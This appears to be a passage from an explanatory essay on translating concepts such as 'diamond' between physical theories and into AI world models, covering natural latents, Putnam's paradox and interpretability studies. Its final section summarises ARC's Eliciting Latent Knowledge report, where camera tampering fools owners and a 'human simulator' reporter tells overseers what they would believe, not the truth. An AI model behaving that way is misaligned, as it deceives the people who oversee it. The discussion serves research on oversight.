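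A crystal illustrates this well because, as the University of Cambridge's *Crystal lattice* explains, its whole structure is built from a repeating motif. Suppose we break two chips from an unknown stone and take an X-ray pattern of each. Either pattern shows whether the stone is diamond, silicon or moissanite, so the kind of material satisfies redundancy. It doesn't quite satisfy mediation, because the chips have more in common than their material. If they keep their original orientation, the lattice angle in one predicts the angle in the other, and they probably contain similar amounts of nitrogen. The natural latent variable for a single stone is therefore something like "diamond, tilted this way, with this much nitrogen".

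"Diamond" only has to satisfy redundancy, because the argument uses mediation only for Bob's variable, not Alice's. Any new theory that fully explains why the two chips match must contain enough information to determine whether the stone is diamond, even if "diamond" isn't one of its basic terms.

The guarantee also tolerates small errors. If we misidentify the material from one chip in a thousand, each chip leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the material. If Bob's variable mediates exactly, the theorem limits the uncertainty after translation to twice that, about 0.023 bits, which corresponds to about one error in 450 stones.

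The chips can't be too small. A reader of an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell objected that you can't tell from a single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom could be part of a cat. Likewise, one carbon atom could come from diamond or graphite. An atom and its four neighbours are enough to rule out graphite, but not to distinguish cubic from hexagonal diamond. Adding the next twelve atoms, for seventeen in all, is enough to distinguish the two pure forms. The chips have to be larger for a crystal that mixes both kinds of layer.

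### What the theorem leaves open

Old and new physics make some different predictions about diamond. Classical physics predicts that a mole of any simple solid needs about 25 joules to warm by one degree, but a mole of diamond at room temperature needs only about 6. Einstein explained the difference with quantum theory in 1907. The theorem still holds, because Alice and Bob need to agree only about the observations they use. For example, both theories can predict that two chips from one diamond give matching X-ray patterns.

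But they do need to agree closely. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, describes two agents with different views of a channel that carries a million-bit message. One is almost sure that the channel copies the message perfectly, and the other is almost sure that the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, since 50 bits of evidence would convert one agent to the other's view. Yet the first agent's natural latent variable contains the whole message, while the second agent's is empty.

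The post also gives a partial repair that constructs the variables differently, but its error bound grows with the number of observations. Several readers replied that a little evidence should sometimes change a concept completely, which seems right. Diamond isn't much like the faulty channel, since no change in physics so far has cast doubt on whether two halves of a diamond have the same structure.

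The theorem also doesn't tell anyone how to do the translation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latent variables. Relearning could help here. If the new theory's variables determine whether a stone is diamond, labelled stones can teach us how, and the theorem gives us a reason to expect that there is something to learn. (Whether anyone could check the result is a separate problem.)

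### Condensation

A single latent variable for a stone combines its material with its tilt and nitrogen. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation separates them. The essay *Condensation* explains the theory with an information desk, where clerks keep notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

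Suppose three chips come from a stone that is equally likely to be diamond or moissanite, and each chip independently has an even chance of containing a flaw. (The arithmetic comes from an example about words in *Elementary condensation*.) If each chip has its own notebook, with one bit for the material and one for the flaw, answering a question about two chips requires reading four bits, although the answers contain only three bits of information because the chips share a material. Moving the material to a notebook tagged with all three chips reduces the reading to three bits. If the new notebook is tagged with only two of the chips, the third chip's notebook must repeat the material, and some questions again require reading four bits. Good organisation therefore stores each piece of shared information in a notebook tagged with exactly the things that share it.

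A large collection of stones and pencils might have one notebook on carbon, covering the diamonds and the graphite, another on the diamond structure, covering only the diamonds, and one for each stone, recording its tilt and nitrogen content. This helps with the qua problem, the question of which kind a word names when a sample belongs to many. The notebook for "diamond" is the one whose tags best match the stones we call diamonds.

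According to the abstract of Eisenstat's September talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (2026), two models of this kind must approximately correspond under certain conditions. These conditions are demanding. *Condensation* points out that some data can't be organised this well even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation it takes to produce an answer once the clerk has the notebooks.

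The 2026 research agenda *Research directions in condensation* calls for examples less artificial than its own, which involves rolls of biased dice. It also describes trouble with intermediate-sized structure, such as the branches of a tree, where one variable in a model may correspond to a few variables in another. Bands of hexagonal stacking inside a cubic diamond might cause the same trouble. If so, "diamond" could translate into a few new concepts instead of one.

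*Elementary condensation*, from April 2026, computed the theory's scores for small language models, apparently for the first time. The theory has no algorithm for finding good notebooks, so the experiment used existing tools to extract candidate concepts. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, one tool got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score. On random passages from the web, none of the tools did noticeably better than storing each word separately, probably because the experiment was limited to concepts tied to fixed positions in a passage, and a random passage has few of those. The experiment didn't test whether two good sets of notebooks agree, which is the claim that matters most for translating "diamond".

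### Choosing what to observe

All these procedures depend on which observations we feed into them, and *Abstractions are not Natural* raises this as a general criticism. A system that can't see colour won't form the concept "blue", and the post suggests that for any concept, we could build a system whose sensors would prevent it from forming that concept. This is a serious problem for communicating with a creature whose senses are unlike ours, but a smaller one for a change of physics, because scientists who adopt a new theory keep the same senses and instruments.

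But the choice of observations can still decide the answer. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are a stone's price tags in two honest shops, they share only the stone's market value, which depends on its origin as well as its material. A laboratory-grown diamond would look more like a cheap garnet than a mined diamond with the same grades. Someone who instead uses X-ray patterns has already assumed that "diamond" names a material, the same assumption that justified giving "carbon lattice" a heavy weight.

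The procedures still improve on choosing weights by hand, because the result depends much less on the exact choice. An X-ray pattern, a density measurement and the shift in scattered laser light are quite different observations, but any of them would group the mined and laboratory-grown diamonds together and exclude the zirconia.

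## When does the mapping fail outright?

X-ray patterns, density and scattered laser light all identify the same stones because all three depend on a real carbon crystal. No real substance played that role for phlogiston, Lewis's example of a hopeless case. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that materials released phlogiston when they burned, and that charcoal was nearly pure phlogiston because it leaves so little ash. There were candidates for what phlogiston might be, but they failed.

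### Phlogiston and basic carbon

Carbon fits what the phlogiston theorists believed about charcoal, but sulphur and metals burn without it. Henry Cavendish thought that phlogiston might be the gas we call hydrogen, but charcoal contains hardly any. In 1871 the chemist William Odling suggested potential energy, which every fuel gives up when it burns, but energy isn't a substance that combines with metals. The weights rule out any single substance. If 100 grams of charcoal burn away almost completely, the phlogiston that left must have weighed nearly 100 grams. But 100 grams of tin become about 127 grams when heated in air until all the tin has turned to oxide. Phlogiston theorists regarded this as the same process, so the phlogiston that left the tin must have weighed minus 27 grams, and a few of them accepted that it had negative weight.

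The sign of this failure is that each case needs a different repair. A chemist who corrects the description of phlogiston to suit charcoal has to correct it again, in a different way, for tin. When physicists discovered the nucleus, they only had to remove "has no parts" from the description of carbon, and that one repair worked for every diamond. "Diamond" would have been like "phlogiston" if the stones called diamonds had turned out to be a dozen materials with only their sparkle in common.

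Someone can also make the mapping fail on purpose, by stipulating that "diamond" means a lattice of carbon atoms without parts. The counting rule of Yudkowsky's classical-atoms agent includes roughly this stipulation. The word then refers to nothing in our universe, however closely our diamonds fit the rest of the description, because the stipulation rules out dropping "without parts". We can distinguish this case from phlogiston by deleting the descriptions one at a time. Deleting "without parts" makes the word refer to every diamond in the world, but no single deletion gives "phlogiston" a referent. The stipulated word fails because of a chosen rule, which people can change.

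### Two equally good candidates

Suppose the new physics divides the stones on the trays equally into two materials, and nobody had ever treated either one as the standard. Lewis considered two verdicts, that the word "diamond" refers to neither material and that it is ambiguous between them. Which verdict is right depends on whether the things people used to say about diamond can be divided between the two materials.

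The word "heat" needed splitting because people once used it both for how hot a thing is and for how much heat it contains. Joseph Black distinguished the two in the 1760s, partly because a pound of water needs far more heat than a pound of mercury to warm by one degree (about thirty times as much, by modern figures). Most earlier remarks about heat had clearly concerned one or the other, so nearly everything worth keeping survived the split. A cook who complained of the heat of a pan, for example, meant its temperature. Not every such word has to be split, and carvers went on using "jade" for two minerals because they seldom needed to distinguish them.

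A tie becomes a failure when the answer to a question depends on which candidate we choose and past usage favours neither. Suppose a jeweller's will leaves "my diamonds" to one daughter and "my other stones" to the other, and his chest contains both of the materials he called diamond. If he intended the first daughter to have everything he called diamond, she gets both materials. But if he wrote "only the true diamonds", a court can't discover which material he meant and has to choose one.

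Two signs distinguish these situations. If measurements on the stones fall into two groups, and a test on one stone predicts the result for another only when both belong to the same group, the word needs to be split into two. If two people then agree about every measurement but still disagree about which stones are diamonds, and each can cite equally good precedents, the word's past use doesn't settle who is right. Hexagonal diamond is a minor case of this kind of tie, because it affects the classification of so few stones.

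### When "hard" and "clear" change too

A change of physics can also affect the words that Lewis's method takes as already understood. The Vickers test defines hardness by a force, and force is not a basic quantity in quantum theory. "Clear" means light goes through, but light inside a crystal is partly a motion of the crystal's electrons, and there is no fact about whether a photon that comes out is the one that went in. "Sold" requires people who own things and persist long enough to transfer them. If the new model reconceives all of these, Lewis's method has no fixed vocabulary for locating diamond.

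The obvious repair is to map all the words together. We replace "diamond", "hard", "glass", "light" and the rest with variables, and look for a set of things in the new model that satisfies the whole theory $T$ at once:

$$\exists x_1\,\exists x_2\cdots\exists x_n\;T(x_1,x_2,\ldots,x_n).$$

If we map one word wrongly, true sentences that connect it to other words can become false. If we mapped "hard" to transparency, for example, "sapphire is harder than window glass" and "black diamond grit is hard" would both become false. The more closely the old words were connected, the fewer sets of things we can map them to while keeping such sentences true.

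Even when one mapping fits perfectly, another can fit equally well. *Putnam's Paradox* (van Fraassen, 1997) gives the example of a geometrical sphere. Countless functions assign coordinates to its surface, each with its own north pole, but we can't single one out because no point on a perfect sphere differs from any other. We can do so for the Earth because we have independent ways to identify a spot on it.

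Diamond has a symmetry of this kind. Its atoms form two interlocking sets, A and B, and each atom's four neighbours all belong to the other set. In a perfect, endless crystal, every true statement stays true if we swap the letters throughout, so no description, however long, can establish which set is A. In moissanite, one set is silicon and the other is carbon, so a description can distinguish them.

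The mapping therefore has a problem if a second solution swaps some of the words and still leaves every sentence true. Scientists have rarely met this problem in practice because they don't revise the meanings of all their words at once. While they revised "force", they kept using the same files on the same pieces of glass, and they could point to both. But if every word in the language becomes a variable, including "causes" and "next to", a second solution always exists.

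### How to make almost any theory true

Hilary Putnam used this to argue that a theory that was ideal by our standards could not be false. His "model-theoretic argument", which van Fraassen quotes from a 1976 lecture, goes roughly as follows.

1. Take a theory that is consistent, predicts every observation correctly and has any other virtue we like. Assume that the world has infinitely many pieces, and that the theory implies this.
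2. By a theorem of logic, such a theory has models of every infinite size. (A model here is a mathematical structure in which all the theory's sentences are true.) Choose one with exactly as many members as the world has pieces.
3. Pair the members with the pieces, one to one, in any way at all.
4. Let each word apply to the pieces whose partners it applies to in the model. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.

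Suppose a tray holds a diamond, a sapphire and a piece of glass, and our whole theory is that the diamond scratches the sapphire, both scratch the glass, and nothing else scratches anything. We can reinterpret "diamond" to refer to the glass, "sapphire" to the diamond, and "glass" to the sapphire. If "scratches" now stands for the relation that the glass has to the other two objects and the diamond has to the sapphire, the theory is still true, although its word "diamond" refers to a piece of glass. There are six such interpretations for three objects and 3,628,800 for ten.

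Putnam's argument is a more serious problem than Newman's objection about grains of sand, because we can't answer it by requiring the relations to be causal. According to Putnam's argument, we can reinterpret the word "causal" along with the others.

Lewis replied in 1984. By van Fraassen's account, Lewis still held that we can define new words with old ones, but he asked how the old words got their reference. If our words refer to whatever makes our total theory true, Putnam is right and practically any theory is true. Lewis found that incredible, so he concluded that something besides our descriptions must constrain reference. He proposed the difference between natural and arbitrary classes as that constraint. Scratching is a natural relation and the list of three pairs above is not, so "scratches" refers to scratching. An ideal theory can then be false if no natural interpretation makes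 it true.

Van Fraassen thinks we can avoid the paradox without natural classes. He argues that we can't specify a rogue interpretation unless we can describe the pieces of the world it assigns words to. If we can describe them, we can also tell that the interpretation is wrong, because any interpretation on which "cat" refers to something other than cats is wrong. A speaker who says so is just using her own language. He concedes that anthropologists who have only recordings of a foreign language can't give this reply, and he thinks it obvious that they could never arrive at a unique translation.

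Van Fraassen seems right about why no physicist has ever worried that "diamond" might refer to glass. But a physicist can't learn from "'diamond' refers to diamond" which arrangement of nuclei and electrons diamond is. Lewis's natural classes are more useful for that if she can find out which classes are natural, but his reply doesn't give her a way to do so. Someone examining the world model of an unfamiliar AI system is closer to the position of van Fraassen's anthropologists, but she is better off than they are if she can put a real diamond in front of the system's camera and see what changes.

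### Finding an algorithm in a random network

A version of Putnam's problem also arises in experiments on neural networks. Researchers who suspect that a network uses a certain algorithm look for an alignment map, which translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs, then take the part of the internal state that supposedly holds one variable in the second run and transplant it into the first. They make the same change in the algorithm and check whether the outputs agree. This test looks much harder to satisfy than Putnam's conditions, because the map has to give the correct result for what would happen if a variable had a different value.

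*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order.

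Their experiments went beyond the theorem to include networks that couldn't perform the task. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The models tested had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned to answer "Juana". With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, whose parameters were still random. A map limited to linear functions came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

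Somebody could use the same method to "find" the diamond cubic structure in a model that had learned nothing about stones. The sign would be that the search works equally well on a random network. Testing the map on new cases is another useful check. The map did badly on sentences with names it hadn't seen in training. It did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, and Sutter and colleagues don't know why. In a different task, the flexible maps also failed to match one algorithm, which the team attributes to the maps not being flexible enough.

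Allowing only simple maps, much as Lewis allowed only natural classes, helps but isn't enough, according to Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model with a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Another part of the model controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two, and a transplant then makes it look as if the model uses the person's sex to choose the verb.

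Here is a version with stones. Suppose a model records whether a stone is lying on velvet ($v=2$) or not ($v=-2$), but never uses this. Separately, it predicts whether the stone will scratch glass ($s=1$) or not ($s=-1$). A map reads the single quantity

$$u=\frac{v+s}{\sqrt2}.$$

A soft bead on a bare table has $v=-2$ and $s=-1$. Transplanting $u$ from an identical bead on velvet, where $v=2$ and $s=-1$, raises it from $-3/\sqrt2$ to $1/\sqrt2$. Because $u$ combines $v$ and $s$ equally, both rise by 2. So $s$ becomes 1, and the model predicts that the bead will scratch glass. An investigator might conclude that the model treats velvet as a cause of hardness. She could discover the mistake by transplanting $v$ alone, which leaves the prediction unchanged, but the parts of a real network aren't labelled.

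Sutter and colleagues found such spurious features in real language models on a grammar task and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful map must pass the transplant test, but that passing doesn't prove a map is faithful.

### Orbits without gravity

A new model might contain no candidate for diamond, even if it predicts everything we observe about diamonds. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers this possibility. It describes a world model as a network of variables linked by arrows, in which one variable might be the diamond's location. It then considers what would happen if people replaced their own model with whichever one predicts best. In the worst case, the best model lacks all the familiar variables, including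 "diamond" and "robber". It might instead keep the names but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices.

Some models without a variable for diamond still determine where the diamonds are. A list of the positions of all the nuclei does this, and the theorem about natural latents covers many less obvious cases. But a model that only has to predict pictures may not need to distinguish diamond from its lookalikes. If a diamond and a piece of moissanite always lead to the same next picture, the model can treat them as identical without making its predictions worse.

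The best evidence that this happens comes from a study of planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has thereby discovered Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens. Each token placed a coordinate in one of 7,000 intervals, each about 2 million kilometres wide. The predictions were excellent, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

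The team then gave the transformer a little further training on new tasks, on the principle that a model reveals what it has learned by how it generalises from a few examples. In Newton's physics, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

$$\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. After training on some true forces, the transformer predicted others badly. The researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't mention distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

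That comparison is somewhat unfair. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to accelerate, so its mass hardly affects its orbit. This makes it hard to infer the force on a planet of unknown mass from its orbit, but it can't explain why distance was missing.

The same team found a similar gap in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always chose legal moves. But when it learned a new task about the board, it was no better than an untrained transformer at giving the same answer for different games that had reached the same position (0.703 against 0.708, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at giving different answers for different positions (0.624 against 0.843). Models tended to group together positions with the same legal moves. The boards they reconstructed often had pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. A model that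 only predicts pictures might group diamond and moissanite together in the same way.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, later traced some of the trouble to the design of the orbit experiment. Dividing space into 7,000 intervals hides which intervals are close together, so the transformer has to learn this. When they tried to read positions from the published model's encoding of the intervals, they got an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Such an imprecise encoding of position makes it hard for the model to learn a law that depends on distance.

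They gave their own transformers continuous coordinates, added noise to the training examples to make them more robust, and varied how much of the orbit the transformers could see. With a long stretch of orbit, a transformer fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Johannes Kepler had done. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. Newton's laws suggest why. If a planet has acceleration $\vec a$ and the time between observations is $\Delta t$, its next position is approximately

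$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\,\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{before}}+\vec a\,(\Delta t)^2.$$

Someone who knows only the last two positions needs the acceleration, but someone with half the orbit can draw the curve.

Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by using one planet and a sun whose pull was the same in every example, and they already knew which law they hoped to find. Still, their result shows that transformers can learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits. More importantly for concept mapping, both of their kinds of transformer could predict orbits, but only one represented force. A physicist who looked for "force" in the other wouldn't find it, but that wouldn't be evidence against forces.

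Similarly, if a model has nothing that corresponds to diamond, the word "diamond" still refers to the stones, even though the search for diamond in that model has failed. To detect this, we could teach the model several new tasks about stones from a few examples each, such as predicting which ones scratch glass, conduct heat well or burn. If it groups the stones differently for each task, as the transformer produced a different law for each sample of solar systems, it probably has no single thing that corresponds to diamond.

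### The diamond in the vault

ARC's report is mainly about a different case, in which the model does represent the diamond but that information is hard to extract. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the picture still looks fine. The predictor has to represent the theft in some way to predict what the camera shows afterwards. The owners therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

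They can train it only on scenes that people understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the diamond's location and reports it. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. The two disagree only when a person would be fooled, which is when the owners need the truth. Mistakes in the training labels make training favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 3 scenes in 1,000, it reproduces all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator reproduces only 997.

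In the 1990s, moissanite fooled the heat probes jewellers used to identify diamond. Asked whether such a stone was diamond, a human simulator would have answered yes because a jeweller with a probe would have, whereas a direct translator would have answered no because the model represented the stone as containing silicon.

ARC argues that preferring simpler reporters may not exclude the human simulator, even though it has to contain a whole model of how people reason. The argument is relevant to any change of physics. The direct translator has to get from the predictor's basic terms to ours, so it becomes more complicated with each layer in between, from fields to atoms to molecules to solid objects. The human simulator doesn't, because the people it imitates stay the same. If the predictor's model is deep enough, the direct translator could be the more complicated of the two. ARC concedes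 that this can't go on forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity.

This failure may leave no sign. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for methods that would work even if the cameras and controls had been connected to a simulation so convincing that no later action could reveal the tampering. The claim "the diamond is still in the vault" is meaningful and false even if the owners can never find out, because the robber has the diamond in his bag and can scratch a window with it.

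In less extreme cases, checking for consistency can help. Suppose tampering occurs in two nearly identical scenes, but a person could see it in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene is probably a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues proposed penalising such inconsistencies, but thought a bad reporter might learn to give consistent reports.

They also set aside cases in which the right answer is unclear, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years. The vault contains diamond throughout, so the case is easy if the question is about the kind. The answer is unclear if the question is whether the vault still contains the owner's particular stone.

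The ARC team considered a deep mismatch between two pictures of the physical world, the sort of change the diamond puzzle describes, a useful source of simple examples but not very likely. If one did occur, they thought people would be unusually well placed to trace how the new structures make up the old ones, and the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out. The history of "carbon" supports this view, since chemists and physicists managed that translation without any general theory of reference.

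They were much more worried about "messy" mismatches, in which a model makes good predictions in ways that don't fit any list of objects and properties. Their example in 2021 was large language models, whose internal workings were only partly recognisable. They thought it plausible both that these models mostly use human concepts and that the models would become harder to understand as they improved. Vafa and colleagues' five laws of gravity are a small example of this kind of mismatch. A physicist can translate "carbon" into protons and electrons because both theories describe what exists, but $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ summarises how one network handled one sample of solar systems, and the next sample gives a different formula.
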